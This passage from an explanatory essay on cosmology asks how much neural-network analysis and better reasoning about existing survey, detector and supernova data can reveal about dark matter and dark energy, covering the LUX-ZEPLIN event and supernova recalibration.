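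In DiRAC's *More precise understanding of dark energy achieved using AI*, Jeffrey describes this as a doubling of precision that would otherwise have taken four times the data, or another 300 million galaxies. That slightly overstates the gain. Four times the data would halve the errors on both matter density and S8, cutting the area of the uncertainty region to a quarter, but the area shrank only to a bit under half. The error on matter density nearly halved, while the error on S8 fell by only a fifth. Measured by area, the network's improvement was equivalent to having about 2.3 to 2.5 times the data. The old analysis had still missed as much information as another 130 to 150 million galaxies would have supplied.

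### Gains that grew and gains that shrank

Two years later, Williamson, Makinen and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results*, extracted more information from the same maps. They used the same simulations and network designs but trained the networks to find information that the power spectrum misses. The figure of merit for matter density, S8 and w together was 60% higher than in 2024 and 2.85 times that of a two-point analysis. Imperial College London described this as around three times more cosmological information in *AI and physics combine to deliver the sharpest weak-lensing view*. But the figure of merit for three parameters is the inverse of the volume of parameter space that the data allow, so doubling the data would also raise it about 2.8 times.

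The improvement was also uneven, and the upper limit on w loosened slightly, from −0.80 to −0.77. After seeing its results, the team discovered that a software bug had hidden a problem in one of its tests, and that its method somewhat underestimated the uncertainties. Fixing this reduced the precision slightly and moved the results by less than 0.3 sigma.

Some of the missing information can be recovered without using a neural network to summarise the map. In *SBi3PCF*, Gebauer, Halder and colleagues (2026) measured the two-point correlation separately in thousands of small patches of the same survey and checked whether it was stronger where there was more mass. This increased the figure of merit for the same three parameters by a factor of 1.59, about the same gain as having 1.4 times as much data.

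A larger reported gain has not held up as well. Nguyen and colleagues analysed simulated clumps of dark matter by fitting the whole three-dimensional map at once. They reported that this measured the strength of the universe's initial density variations three to five times more precisely than the standard analysis, which combines the power spectrum and bispectrum. Spezzati, Marinucci and Simonović (2025), in *Equivalence of the field-level inference and conventional analyses on large scales*, redid the standard analysis for the same set-up and got errors similar to those from the whole map. The whole-map method was as precise as Nguyen and colleagues had reported, but the standard analysis was apparently much more precise than they had found. Spezzati and colleagues could not fully explain the discrepancy. *Cosmology inference with perturbative forward modeling at the field level* (2025)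 also found hardly any difference between the two methods.

The gain depends on the data and on the question. Stadler (2026), in *Cosmological information from field-level analysis in redshift space*, used mock data that resemble one of DESI's galaxy samples. Fitting the whole map meant adjusting 729,004 numbers, nearly all describing the initial distribution of matter. This doubled the precision on the strength of the initial variations compared with the standard summaries, but did not improve the precision on the density of matter. With twice as much noise, the improvement fell to a factor of 1.7. Stadler included smaller scales than the studies that found little difference, where gravity has made the map less Gaussian.

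This is good evidence for the modest claim. Better analysis of real surveys has repeatedly improved results as much as having 1.4 to four times the data would, and one set of maps yielded two large improvements within three years. But all of these analyses measured the parameters of existing theories.

### AlphaFold and its examples

In biology, computation has answered an empirical question outright. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take years. The sequence of amino acids largely determines the shape, so the difficulty is computing one from the other. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted most of the shapes in a blind contest called CASP about as accurately as experiments measure them. Entrants in CASP are given the sequences of proteins and predict their shapes before the experimental results are published.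 One laboratory had failed for about ten years to interpret its X-ray data on a protein, and AlphaFold's prediction let it work out the structure in half an hour.

The strong claim predicts successes like this last one, where the decisive data already existed and only a better idea was missing. But AlphaFold learned from huge databases of protein sequences and roughly 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured over half a century. Biologists trusted it because they could compare its predictions with measurements that were not in its training data.

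Cosmologists have only one universe to observe and no labelled examples of dark matter, so they train their networks on simulations in which programmers have already decided how dark matter and dark energy behave. Jeffrey and colleagues let w differ from −1 but kept it constant in each simulated universe, and all their dark matter was cold. A network trained on these simulations can estimate w very well, but it could not discover that dark energy was slowly turning into dark matter, because none of the simulations include that process. Someone would first have to think of the theory and simulate it.

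### Fisher information and cosmic variance

Statisticians can calculate a limit on how precisely any analysis could measure a parameter θ. They use the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the probabilities of the possible data depend on θ:

I(θ) = average of [d ln P(D | θ) / dθ]².

The information I about a parameter θ is high when a small change in θ would make the data much more or less likely. Under the Cramér–Rao bound, any method that is right on average has a typical error of at least 1/√I. A single reading with a bell-curve error of standard deviation σ has I = 1/σ². The information from independent readings adds up, so a hundred readings with an error of 10% each can give a combined error of 1% at best, however clever the analysis.

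Parts of a map are often not independent. *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026) reports that simulated universes with eight times the volume improved a network's estimates by less than the expected factor of √8, or about 2.8. The paper suggests this is because gravity mixes the patterns, which destroys information, or because different parameters have effects that are hard to tell apart.

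Cosmology has a further limit because we can see only one sky. Cosmologists break a map of the microwave background into patterns labelled by a number l, the *multipole*. Patterns with multipole l have features about 180/l degrees across, and there are exactly 2l + 1 independent ones. A theory does not predict how strong each pattern is in our sky. It predicts the average squared strength over all the skies that could have arisen, and we have only 2l + 1 examples from which to estimate that average. If the map is Gaussian, each squared strength scatters by √2 times the average, so the estimate has an uncertainty of

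√[2 / (2l + 1)].

This is *cosmic variance*.

| Multipole l | Size of features | Independent patterns | Smallest possible uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the quadrupole) | 90° | 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 18° | 21 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.8° | 201 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.18° | 2,001 | 3% |

Even a perfect reasoner with a perfect instrument would face the same 63% uncertainty. This matters because the quadrupole in our sky is only about a fifth as strong as Lambda-CDM predicts. If the model is right, a quadrupole that weak would occur by chance about one time in 20, and remeasuring the same temperatures cannot show whether ours is a coincidence. Dark energy also has one of its few direct effects on the microwave background at these largest scales, where the uncertainty is greatest.

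The Planck satellite has reached the limit for temperature measurements on scales down to about a tenth of a degree. The microwave background is so nearly Gaussian that little can be left to find in that part of the data. Maps of galaxies and lensing contain many more patterns, and analysts are still some way from the limit there.

### Errors in the simulations

Unmodelled errors usually stop an analysis before it reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, which assumes that the likelihood is correct. If chance contributes an error of 2% and some effect missing from the simulations contributes 1%, the total is √(2² + 1²), or 2.2%, because independent errors add as squares. Extracting four times as much information halves the chance error and reduces the total to 1.4%. Another factor of four reduces it to 1.1%, but further improvement is small because the 1% error remains. Correcting such errors can also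 change the conclusions, as when astronomers recalibrated old supernova observations and the evidence for evolving dark energy weakened.

Neural networks make this problem worse, because they pick up on any difference between simulations, including quirks of the software. In *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-body Simulations* (2025), a network trained on simulations from one gravity program gave good results on those from several others but biased results on those from Ramses. Simulations that include gas and stars differ more from one another. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (2026) describes a network that failed when tested on simulations that used a different model of how galaxies form, and notes that few networks in earlier tests coped with such a change.

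Careful teams therefore leave out some of the information in their data. Hahn and colleagues restricted their neural network until it gave acceptable answers on simulations made by other methods. Without that restriction it was more than twice as precise, but they could not trust the result. Jeffrey and colleagues found that an extra statistic, which tracks how neighbouring galaxies naturally line up, would have made their value of S8 more precise. They left it out, mainly because they had too few simulations in the narrow range it pointed to. They were also wary because their maps included smaller scales than those on which other researchers had tested the model of this alignment.

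Some of the discarded information can be recovered. An early SimBIG analysis used *wavelets*, which pick out patterns of a given size at each place, but equally good networks gave clearly different answers for the same real galaxies, which cast doubt on the result. In *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of the wavelet summary on which different simulators disagreed and adjusted the rest. The networks then agreed, and the errors were still smaller than those of the standard analysis, by a factor of 1.4 for matter density and 3.1 for clumpiness.

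A more capable reasoner could probably get more from existing data by writing better simulations, since the laws that govern ordinary gas are known. But exploding stars and black holes push gas out of galaxies, and no computer can simulate this in detail across a whole survey. Programmers instead use simplified recipes, which they adjust until the simulated galaxies look like real ones. If two recipes pass that test but give different maps of matter, astronomers have to measure the gas to choose between them.

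## What would it take to learn what dark matter is?

Uncertainty about how exploding stars push gas around also makes it harder to learn what dark matter is made of, because some candidates differ mainly in the small galaxies they predict. Other candidates would look the same in any map of the sky, so physicists have to search for them with detectors. The candidates' masses in the table below span nearly 80 powers of ten, and each kind of search covers only a small part of that range.

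| Candidate | Typical mass | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralight field | from about 10⁻²² eV | waves that smooth out the smallest clumps of dark matter |
| Axion | mostly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ eV | microwaves of one exact frequency in a strong magnetic field |
| Sterile neutrino | thousands of eV | X-rays with half the particle's mass-energy |
| WIMP | 10⁹ to 10¹⁴ eV | recoiling atomic nuclei, and gamma rays where WIMPs meet |
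| Primordial black hole | 10¹⁴ to 10²⁰ kg | brief distortions of light from objects behind it |
| Modified gravity | no particle | ordinary matter alone determines how galaxies move |

Astronomers have narrowed the range of possible masses for ultralight dark matter particles mostly with data they already had. Such a particle behaves as a wave of length h/(mv), where h is Planck's constant, m the mass and v the speed. A particle with a mass of 10⁻²² eV moving at 100 kilometres per second has a wavelength of about 4,000 light years, and dark matter made of such particles cannot form clumps much smaller than that. If the particle makes up all the dark matter, the speeds of stars in two very faint galaxies seem to require a mass at least a thousand times greater.

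Sterile neutrinos, one candidate for dark matter, would be heavier than the known neutrinos and, unlike them, would not interact through the weak force. In 2014 two teams found a faint, unexplained X-ray signal at 3,500 eV in archived observations. The signal would fit a sterile neutrino of 7,000 eV. Other physicists then searched archived observations of places where the particle should have produced the same signal and did not find it. Some also could not reproduce the original result. The best evidence for this candidate and the best reasons to doubt it both came from reanalyzing existing data.

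Much of what we know about whether primordial black holes could be dark matter comes from calculation. Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that black holes slowly evaporate, so any that began with less than about 5 × 10¹¹ kilograms would be gone by now. Telescope observations later ruled out most of the heavier ones as the main ingredient of dark matter. The remaining range of masses is typical of asteroids, and better calculations have widened it. Earlier limits assumed that gamma-ray bursts come from regions small enough for a tiny black hole to visibly distort their light, but most of these regions turned out to be too large.

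Progress on axions and WIMPs has depended heavily on new instruments. Physicists proposed the axion in the late 1970s to explain why the neutron, which contains charged quarks, has no measurable separation between its positive and negative charge. An axion detector is a metal cavity in a strong magnetic field, tuned like a radio to one narrow band of frequencies at a time. The frequency to search depends on the axion's mass, which is unknown. A mass of one millionth of an electronvolt corresponds to 242 megahertz. Physicists have not yet searched most of the likely range of masses.

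WIMPs became the favourite candidate because particles that interact about as strongly as the weak force would leave roughly the right amount of dark matter. In the hot early universe, they would have destroyed one another in collisions until they were too thinly spread to meet. The same reasoning limits their mass to about 10¹⁴ eV, since heavier particles could not have destroyed one another fast enough. Below that mass, detectors have provided most of the constraints. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ) has set an upper limit on the effective target area that a proton or neutron presents to a WIMP. In a talk, Penning (2026) gave LZ's best limit as 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres, for a WIMP about 40 times as heavy as a proton. That area is about 10²² times smaller than that of the proton itself.

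### Modified gravity and the Bullet Cluster

The best-known alternative to dark matter is modified Newtonian dynamics, or MOND, which Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983. It changes the law of gravity where accelerations are very small, below about a₀ = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. There the actual acceleration is √(g a₀), where g is Newton's value. For a star on a circular orbit far from the centre of a galaxy of mass M, this gives

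v⁴ = G M a₀.

The distance has dropped out, so stars farther out should move just as fast. A galaxy with 16 times as much ordinary matter should rotate twice as fast. Real galaxies follow this rule closely, including many faint ones that astronomers had not yet measured in 1983. To explain the rule with dark matter, physicists have to show that it results from the way galaxies form, which is a difficult calculation.

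MOND does worse in clusters of galaxies, where it still needs about twice as much matter as astronomers can see. Most of the ordinary matter in the Bullet Cluster is gas, so the simplest versions of modified gravity predict the strongest lensing around the gas, but astronomers found it around the galaxies.

Supporters of modified gravity have two replies. Some versions of the theory contain extra fields whose pull need not be centred on the visible matter. Other versions add unseen matter, such as ordinary neutrinos with a mass of about 2 electronvolts. The KATRIN experiment in Germany has since ruled out ordinary neutrinos that heavy by showing that they weigh less than half an electronvolt. A heavier sterile neutrino could still supply the unseen matter, but the theory would then need both a new law of gravity and a new particle.

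The Bullet Cluster once seemed to pose a problem for dark matter too. A shock wave in its gas moves at about 4,700 kilometres per second, and clusters in simulations of the standard model seldom collide so fast. In 2007 new simulations resolved the problem without any new observation. They showed that the gas ahead of the shock was falling towards it, and that the smaller cluster was moving at only about 2,700 kilometres per second.

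Existing data on nearby stars may also be enough to test MOND. Two stars that orbit each other far enough apart have accelerations below a₀, and MOND predicts that they move up to about 20% faster than Newton's law allows. Teams using the same catalogue from the Gaia satellite have reached opposite conclusions, largely because they disagree about how many pairs contain a hidden third star. A better analyst might settle this dispute.

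### The LUX-ZEPLIN event

LZ's single unexplained event is the most interesting recent hint of a dark matter particle. The detector has seven tonnes of liquid xenon in its active region. A particle that hits a xenon atom causes a flash of light and knocks electrons loose. An electric field pulls the electrons up into a layer of gas, where they cause a second flash. The delay between the flashes gives the depth of the collision, and their relative brightness usually shows whether the particle hit the atom's electrons or its nucleus. The second flash is dimmer relative to the first when a particle hits the nucleus, as neutrons and WIMPs do, than when it hits the electrons, as gamma rays and other common radiation do.

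*Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reported the LZ collaboration's earlier search for the simplest kinds of WIMP, which would mostly cause weak recoils. In the new search, the collaboration used 220 days of the same data, recorded between March 2023 and April 2024, to look for recoils of up to about 270 keV (thousand electronvolts). LZ (2026) reported one event, a recoil of 248 keV with statistical and systematic errors of 23 keV each.

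*Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (Di Mauro, 2026) describes the event, which happened well inside the xenon on 16 June 2023 at 21:22:39 UTC. Its second flash was 6.7 sigma dimmer than is typical when a particle hits an electron, and 1.5 sigma dimmer than is typical when one hits a nucleus. The team had removed a radioactive cobalt calibration source 25 minutes earlier, but from the opposite side of the detector. The team had last calibrated the detector with neutrons eight days before the event. The team found nothing wrong with the detector near that time or place.

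The event's significance is 3.4 sigma under the theories that fit it best. Background alone would produce an excess this large about once in 3,000 tries. But the team tested many theories, and the more theories it tests, the more likely one is to match a chance event. Correcting for this *look-elsewhere effect* lowers the significance to 2.6 sigma, or about once in 200 tries. The correction is equivalent to assuming the team made about 14 independent searches.

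Before announcing the result, the researchers spent months looking for an ordinary explanation. Fernandez (2026), in *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter*, describes an internal review led by Hugh Lippincott and late cross-checks of one troubling background by a graduate student, Jeonghwa Kim. An outer layer of xenon was especially useful, because radiation that can be mistaken for dark matter often leaves a signal there too. The researchers could not explain the event, but their spokesperson, Rick Gaitskell, said the team was not claiming to have seen dark matter. *Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review of such experiments, calls the event intriguing but says it needs further investigation.

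### How well does anyone know the background?

The two flashes from this event could also have come from an electron. *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and Nishitha TP, 2026) examines what that would require. An electron recoil of about 70 keV releases the right total of light and charge, but 94% of the loosened electrons would have to rejoin their atoms before the field could pull them away, compared with about 72% normally. This would make the first flash brighter and the second dimmer. According to the software the collaboration released, this happens about once in eight million such recoils.

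The timing and pattern of the light fit either kind of recoil, so the main argument against an electron recoil, and for something new, is that LZ expected only 0.0106 background events in this part of the data. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that the published calibration does not establish such a small number. They constructed other probability curves with the same average and spread as LZ's, and nearly the same shape in the middle. The chance of an event this extreme differed between the curves by a factor of more than 100,000. Even a curve that differed from LZ's by less than half a percent at the points they compared doubled the expected background.

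The collaboration had noted that no events lie between this one and the ordinary electron recoils, where a curve that predicts more background should produce some. But the gap is narrow, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate that all their curves predict well under one event in it. They also found that a formula printed in LZ's supplement, taken literally, gives about 0.60 background events. The released software gives a narrower spread, which agrees with the published total, so the printed formula may simply contain a mistake. Still, the discrepancy shows how strongly the background estimate depends on the spread.

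None of this shows that the event was background. The curves are mathematical examples and are not proposed as models of real xenon. But the objection is about information missing from the published record, and the suggested remedy is to measure how often electron recoils give such extreme results.

### One event, many particles

Theorists responded quickly. By 21 October, seven weeks after the announcement, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues could cite more than a hundred papers on possible sources of the event.

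The simplest WIMP is a poor explanation for a recoil of 248 keV. Its collisions become much rarer as the recoil energy rises, so it should also have caused many weaker recoils, which LZ did not see. Di Mauro prefers a particle that has to jump to a slightly heavier state when it hits a nucleus. The jump uses energy, so slow particles cannot make it and the weak recoils disappear. A particle of 1,000 GeV (billion electronvolts), roughly 1,000 times the mass of a proton, fits if the two states differ by 297 keV.

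One such particle is the Higgsino, the supersymmetric partner of the Higgs boson. Freese and Theodosopoulos (2026) also propose it in *Higgsino dark matter interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN 248 keV nuclear-recoil event*. The known amount of dark matter fixes its mass at about 1,100 GeV, and Di Mauro finds that its two states must differ by 377 keV. A Higgsino would have to hit a typical xenon nucleus at nearly 790 kilometres per second to supply that much energy. In Di Mauro's model of the Galaxy, the fastest dark matter reaches Earth at about 794 kilometres per second. If the Galaxy's escape speed is as low as 485 kilometres per second, as one recent estimate suggests, no dark matter bound to the Galaxy would be fast enough, and the two states would have to differ by less.

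Quite different particles could also explain the event. Lou and Lu (2026), in *Fermionic Dark Matter Absorption and the High-Energy Event in LUX-ZEPLIN*, suggest that a xenon nucleus absorbed a particle of only 0.247 GeV. Uttayarat, Julio and Primulando (2026), in *DM induced neutron disappearance as the origin of the LZ nuclear recoil*, suggest that a particle of 5 or 50 GeV destroyed a neutron inside the nucleus. Across all the proposals, the masses differ by a factor of more than 4,000. Any theory that predicts an average of one event gives a 37% chance of seeing exactly one, so a single event can do little to distinguish between them.

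Reasoning from existing data has already reduced the list a little. Chattaraj, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Elastic Neutrino Scattering Account for the LZ230616 Event?*, calculated that a neutrino bouncing off a nucleus could not have caused the event in any of the scenarios they considered. Some of the proposed particles would also collect inside the Sun and produce neutrinos that the IceCube detector in Antarctica could pick up. Elahi and Schwaller (2026), in *A Vector-Like Lepton Interpretation of the High-Energy Nuclear Recoil Candidate in LUX-ZEPLIN*, report that IceCube's existing limits test part of the range their own theory needs. But theorists can often adjust a model to escape such limits. *Modular $S_4$ Inverse Seesaw at the LZ High-Recoil Frontier* (2026) notes that a heavier Higgsino can again agree with both LZ and IceCube.

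Using argon instead of xenon as the target could distinguish some of the theories. *Argon as the test of two interpretations* (2026) calculates that DEAP-3600, a detector filled with liquid argon, would record between 6 and 26 events under one explanation and none under another. Argon nuclei are much lighter than xenon nuclei, so a particle that needs 300 keV to change state would have to hit an argon nucleus at more than 1,200 kilometres per second. Dark matter bound to the Galaxy does not move that fast, so a clear signal in argon would count heavily against this kind of particle.

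### What more data from LZ could show

LZ is working towards a total of 1,000 days of data, and Fernandez reports that the team is calibrating and analysing a further set about twice the size of the first. If events arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance of seeing none in a time t is e^(−rt). If the true rate is one event per 220 days, a further 1,000 days should produce about 4.5 events, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−4.5), or about 1%. But LZ may have been lucky to see even one event, and the true rate could be much lower.

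| True rate | Expected in 440 more days | Chance of none | Expected in 1,000 more days | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 220 days | 2 | 14% | 4.5 | 1% |
| A fifth of that | 0.4 | 67% | 0.9 | 40% |
| LZ's estimate of the background | 0.02 | 98% | 0.05 | 95% |

Another 1,000 days without an event would nearly rule out the higher rate. It would be only weak evidence against the lower rate, because that result is about 2.4 times as likely under background alone as under the lower rate.

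Three more events in that time would look like a discovery, because the chance of that result is only about 1 in 55,000 if LZ's estimate of the background is right. But if the true background were 0.60 events per 220 days, as in the printed formula, three or more events would turn up about half the time. More data of the same kind would not resolve this. The team would also have to measure the background better, or another detector would have to see the same thing.

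### The neutrino fog

Larger detectors will face a background that no shield can block. Neutrinos from the Sun and the atmosphere pass through the Earth, and occasionally one bounces off a nucleus just as a WIMP would. *Searches for Light Dark Matter and Evidence of Coherent Elastic Neutrino-Nucleus Scattering* (2026) reports a significant signal from solar neutrinos in the LZ detector, at recoil energies of 1 to 6 keV, and no sign of dark matter particles with masses of 3 to 9 GeV.

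Physicists can subtract the neutrinos only as well as they can predict them. If they expect N neutrino events and know the rate to within a fraction f, the uncertainty in the total is

√[N + (fN)²].

The first term is the error from chance, and the second is the error in the prediction. If f is 10%, each term contributes an error of 10 when there are 100 neutrino events. With 10,000 events, chance contributes 100 and the prediction contributes 1,000, so 500 dark matter events would go unnoticed in the total. Running the detector for longer increases the signal and the prediction error in the same proportion.

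Neutrinos can produce recoils in a detector that resemble those from WIMPs, a background called the *neutrino fog*. Physicists used to call it the neutrino floor, but Penning describes it as "not a hard floor". Neutrinos and WIMPs usually produce slightly different ranges of recoil energy, so a detector that records enough events can use the difference to tell them apart. The hardest WIMP to distinguish has a mass of about 6 GeV, because its recoils in xenon have almost the same energies as those from solar neutrinos.

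More intelligence could help to predict the neutrinos, but the best way to distinguish them from dark matter is to measure the direction of each recoil. Solar neutrinos come from the direction of the Sun, while dark matter should come mostly from the direction of Cygnus, the constellation towards which the Sun is moving. Liquid xenon detectors do not record the direction of a recoil well enough to separate the two. Detectors filled with gas might, but they would have to be enormous because gas is so thin.

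### If dark matter interacts only through gravity

Every detector described so far can detect dark matter only if it interacts in some way other than through gravity, and it might not. The rapid expansion of the early universe could have created particles through gravity alone, and their gravity would be enough to explain the orbits of stars.

Some physicists have proposed using arrays of extremely sensitive mechanical sensors to detect the gravitational pull of single dark matter particles, which would have to be very heavy. A particle of 22 micrograms, the natural mass scale of quantum gravity, would change the speed of an object a millimetre from its path by about 10⁻²⁰ metres per second. If all dark matter consisted of such particles, roughly one a year would cross an area of four square metres. The pull of a 1,000 GeV particle would be 10¹⁶ times weaker, and nobody has a realistic way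 to detect it.

Maps of the sky could still reveal some properties of dark matter of this kind, such as whether it behaves as a wave or moved fast in the early universe. They could also reveal black holes, which are each heavy enough to bend light noticeably. But if the particles are cold and weigh more than a few thousand electronvolts, a galaxy's gravity depends on their total mass and hardly at all on how many there are. Particles of 1,000 GeV and of 100,000 GeV would produce the same orbits and the same lensing, and detectors would find neither. Because of the dark degeneracy, even the division between dark matter and dark energy would then rest partly on assumption.

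Failed searches would slowly make it more believable that dark matter interacts only through gravity. Suppose a physicist gives this a 10% chance, and a new experiment has a 50% chance of detecting dark matter if it also interacts in some other way. If the experiment finds nothing, the 10% rises to about 18%. After many such failures, physicists might agree that dark matter interacts only through gravity and still have no idea what the particle's mass is.

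### What a perfect reasoner could do now

Pure calculation could help most with axions. If they formed after the universe's early burst of expansion, the known amount of dark matter should determine their mass. The physics is well defined, but axions would have formed in a tangle of thin, string-like structures that computers cannot simulate over a large enough range of sizes, so estimates run from about 25 to several hundred millionths of an electronvolt. A perfect reasoner could find the right value and tell experimenters where to tune their cavity detectors, which might save them decades. It could also work out whether dark matter explains the regularities in galaxy rotation that MOND predicts.

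The recorded data are also worth re-examining. LZ's event went unnoticed for about three years in data the team had already searched for something else. Other xenon experiments, such as XENONnT in Italy and PandaX-4T in China, may have similar events in their archives. Since the laws governing atoms are known, a perfect reasoner might even calculate how often an electron recoil in xenon looks like a nuclear one. But the answer also depends on trace impurities and the exact electric field inside the detector.

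An intelligent system could not tell from one recoil whether the dark matter particle weighed 0.247 GeV or 1,100 GeV if both theories predicted that recoil equally well and fit all other existing data. It also could not confirm its own prediction of the axion's mass. Its calculation would give the mass axions must have if they make up dark matter, but axions may not exist, and cavity experiments have not yet collected data at most of the frequencies where they might be found.

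## What would it take to learn what dark energy is?

Physicists can look for axions in the laboratory, but nearly everything they know about dark energy comes from measuring how the universe has expanded. They now most want to know whether its density has changed. If it has, dark energy is not a cosmological constant.

### Three measurements of one expansion

Galaxy maps contain a natural ruler. Sound waves in the early universe's plasma left slightly more matter at a fixed distance from each dense spot. That distance has since grown to about 480 million light years as space expanded, and galaxies are still a little more likely to lie that far apart. Cosmologists call this pattern *baryon acoustic oscillations*. DESI measures how long the ruler looks at different redshifts, which shows how far away the galaxies are and how fast space was expanding when their light left them.

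In a flat universe, the expansion rate H at redshift z follows

H(z)² = H₀² [Ωm(1 + z)³ + (1 − Ωm) X(z)],

where H₀ is today's rate, Ωm is matter's share of today's total density, and X(z) is the density of dark energy relative to its present value. For a cosmological constant, X is always 1. The distance to a galaxy depends on 1/H, added up over all the redshifts in between. Because of the dark degeneracy, distances alone cannot separate Ωm from X, so cosmologists assume a simple form for X and combine several kinds of observation.

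Supernovae alone only weakly constrain how w changes. Popovic, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program*, fitted w0 and wa to about 1,800 of them and got a wa of −7.5, with an error of about 4 either way. Adding data from the microwave background, which give the density of matter and the length of the ruler, cut the error to about 0.5, and adding DESI's galaxy maps cut it to 0.21. Supernovae remain useful because cosmic variance limits the galaxy maps in nearby space, which is too small to contain many copies of the ruler.

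The evidence for changing dark energy is a mismatch between these measurements. If dark energy is constant, the supernovae imply that matter makes up 33.0 ± 1.5% of the universe, and DESI's ruler implies 29.7 ± 0.9%. Supernovae and the microwave background together give 31.7 ± 0.5%. No two of these figures differ by more than about 2 sigma, but the measurements all fit better if w varies with time and matter makes up about 31%.

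A constant w other than −1 does not remove the mismatch. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the supernovae then fit best with w above −1 and the microwave background with w below −1. Fitting all the data at once gives w = −1.002 ± 0.017, which looks like a precise confirmation of the cosmological constant but is a compromise between data sets that disagree. The paper warns against trusting this value.

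### The results of 2025 and 2026

*DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, March 2025) presented the galaxy measurements from DESI's first three years. Combined with the microwave background, these measurements favoured changing dark energy over a cosmological constant by 3.1 sigma. Adding supernovae changed the figure to 2.8 sigma with the Pantheon+ catalogue, 3.8 with Union3 and 4.2 with the Dark Energy Survey catalogue. Pantheon+ and Union3 combine observations from many telescopes, whereas the Dark Energy Survey found most of its supernovae with one telescope in Chile.

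*Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026), the Dark Energy Survey's own full analysis, combined the survey's supernovae, its measurement of the ruler, and its maps of lensing and galaxy clustering. The best fit to these data alone differs from a cosmological constant by 2.2 sigma. With DESI and the microwave background added, the best fit is w0 = −0.82 ± 0.05 and wa = −0.63, with an error of about 0.2, and the difference is 3.0 sigma. The team then left out one kind of data at a time. In the table, a higher figure of merit means tighter constraints on w0 and wa.

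| Data left out | Difference from a cosmological constant | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 sigma | 222 |
| Lensing and clustering | 3.2 sigma | 202 |
| Supernovae | 2.6 sigma | 66 |
| Galaxy ruler | 2.4 sigma | 96 |
| Microwave background | 2.3 sigma | 110 |

The best fit always had w0 above −1 and wa below zero, so no single kind of data is responsible for the whole effect. The result without supernovae is especially useful because a mistake in measuring their brightness could not have caused it.

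Taken literally, the best-fitting values imply a strange history in which the density of dark energy rose as space expanded until a little over four billion years ago, when it was about 9% higher than now, and has fallen since. Any w below −1 means the density rises as space expands, which cosmologists call *phantom* behaviour.

### How recalibration changed the answer

The 4.2-sigma result depended on very precise comparisons of brightness. The Dark Energy Survey observed its distant supernovae with its own camera, but data on the nearby ones came from other telescopes. The astronomer George Efstathiou pointed out that the evidence for changing dark energy requires the two sets of brightness measurements to be consistent to within 0.01 magnitudes, or about 1%. He also compared supernovae that appear in both Pantheon+ and the Dark Energy Survey's catalogue, and found that the catalogues disagreed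 by an average of 0.04 magnitudes on the difference in brightness between near and far ones. Members of the survey traced this disagreement to improvements in their methods and argued that it was not an error.

Popovic and colleagues then reworked the survey's analysis from the start. They compared the telescopes again using white dwarfs, whose light physicists can calculate well, and spectra from the Gaia satellite. They also retrained the model that converts a supernova's changing brightness and colour into a distance. When they tried to reproduce the original result, they found two mistakes:

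- The simulations that correct for missed supernovae used an approximate formula for how dust reddens light. It was accurate for one kind of dust but not for the range of dust in the simulations.
- Someone had rounded the weight of each of nine calibration tests from 1/3 to 0.3, which made the uncertainty in brightness about 20% too small.

Camilleri and colleagues report that the dust formula alone changed the estimate of the density of matter by about 1 sigma.

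The new analysis used nearly the same supernovae, 1,718 of which appear in both versions, but the evidence for changing dark energy fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. Newer measurements of the microwave background caused part of this drop. Popovic and colleagues got 4.0 sigma when they combined those measurements with the old supernova distances, so the revised distances account for the other 0.8 sigma.

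The constraints on changing dark energy from supernovae alone had moved by less than 0.2 sigma. This small shift had a large effect on the combined result because each kind of data allows a long, narrow band of possible values for w0, wa and the density of matter. When two bands cross at a shallow angle, moving one slightly sideways moves the crossing point a long way.

Other catalogues changed too. Supernovae in massive galaxies are slightly brighter than others after the usual corrections, so astronomers need to know each galaxy's mass. When a team led by Taylor Hoyt re-estimated these masses in a consistent way, the preference for changing dark energy rose from 2.8 to 3.2 sigma with Pantheon+ and fell from 3.8 to 3.4 with Union3. The range across the three catalogues narrowed from 2.8–4.2 sigma to 3.2–3.4.

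In September 2026, *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported on a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae, evidently Unite. Camilleri and colleagues made Unite by merging Pantheon+ with the Dark Energy Survey's supernovae and treating all 2,884 in the same way. Combined with DESI and the microwave background, it gives w0 = −0.86 and wa = −0.60, and favours changing dark energy at 3.3 sigma. A companion paper on galaxy masses, also titled *Supernovae Unite* (2026), reports that the three older catalogues now agree.

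The catalogues share many supernovae, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Of Union3's 2,087 supernovae, 1,363 are also in Pantheon+ (*Study of dynamical dark energy*, 2026). In *Stable cosmology under flexible covariances*, Kolonia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this overlap, or underestimated errors, could explain the preference for changing dark energy. They let the data determine the size of the errors and the correlation between catalogues, and the preference fell only from 3.15 to 3.07 sigma. But their method only makes the errors larger or more correlated, so it does not account for a calibration mistake, which would shift the distances themselves.

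This history partly supports the strong claim. Anyone who checked the code carefully enough could have found the dust formula and the rounding mistake without a new observation, and a very capable reasoner might have found both before publication. Using consistent galaxy masses also brought two catalogues closer together. But Popovic and colleagues also needed the white dwarf and Gaia observations, and some of the information they wanted no longer existed. The original analysis included a modified set of dust parameters, and nobody could say where the modifications had come from.

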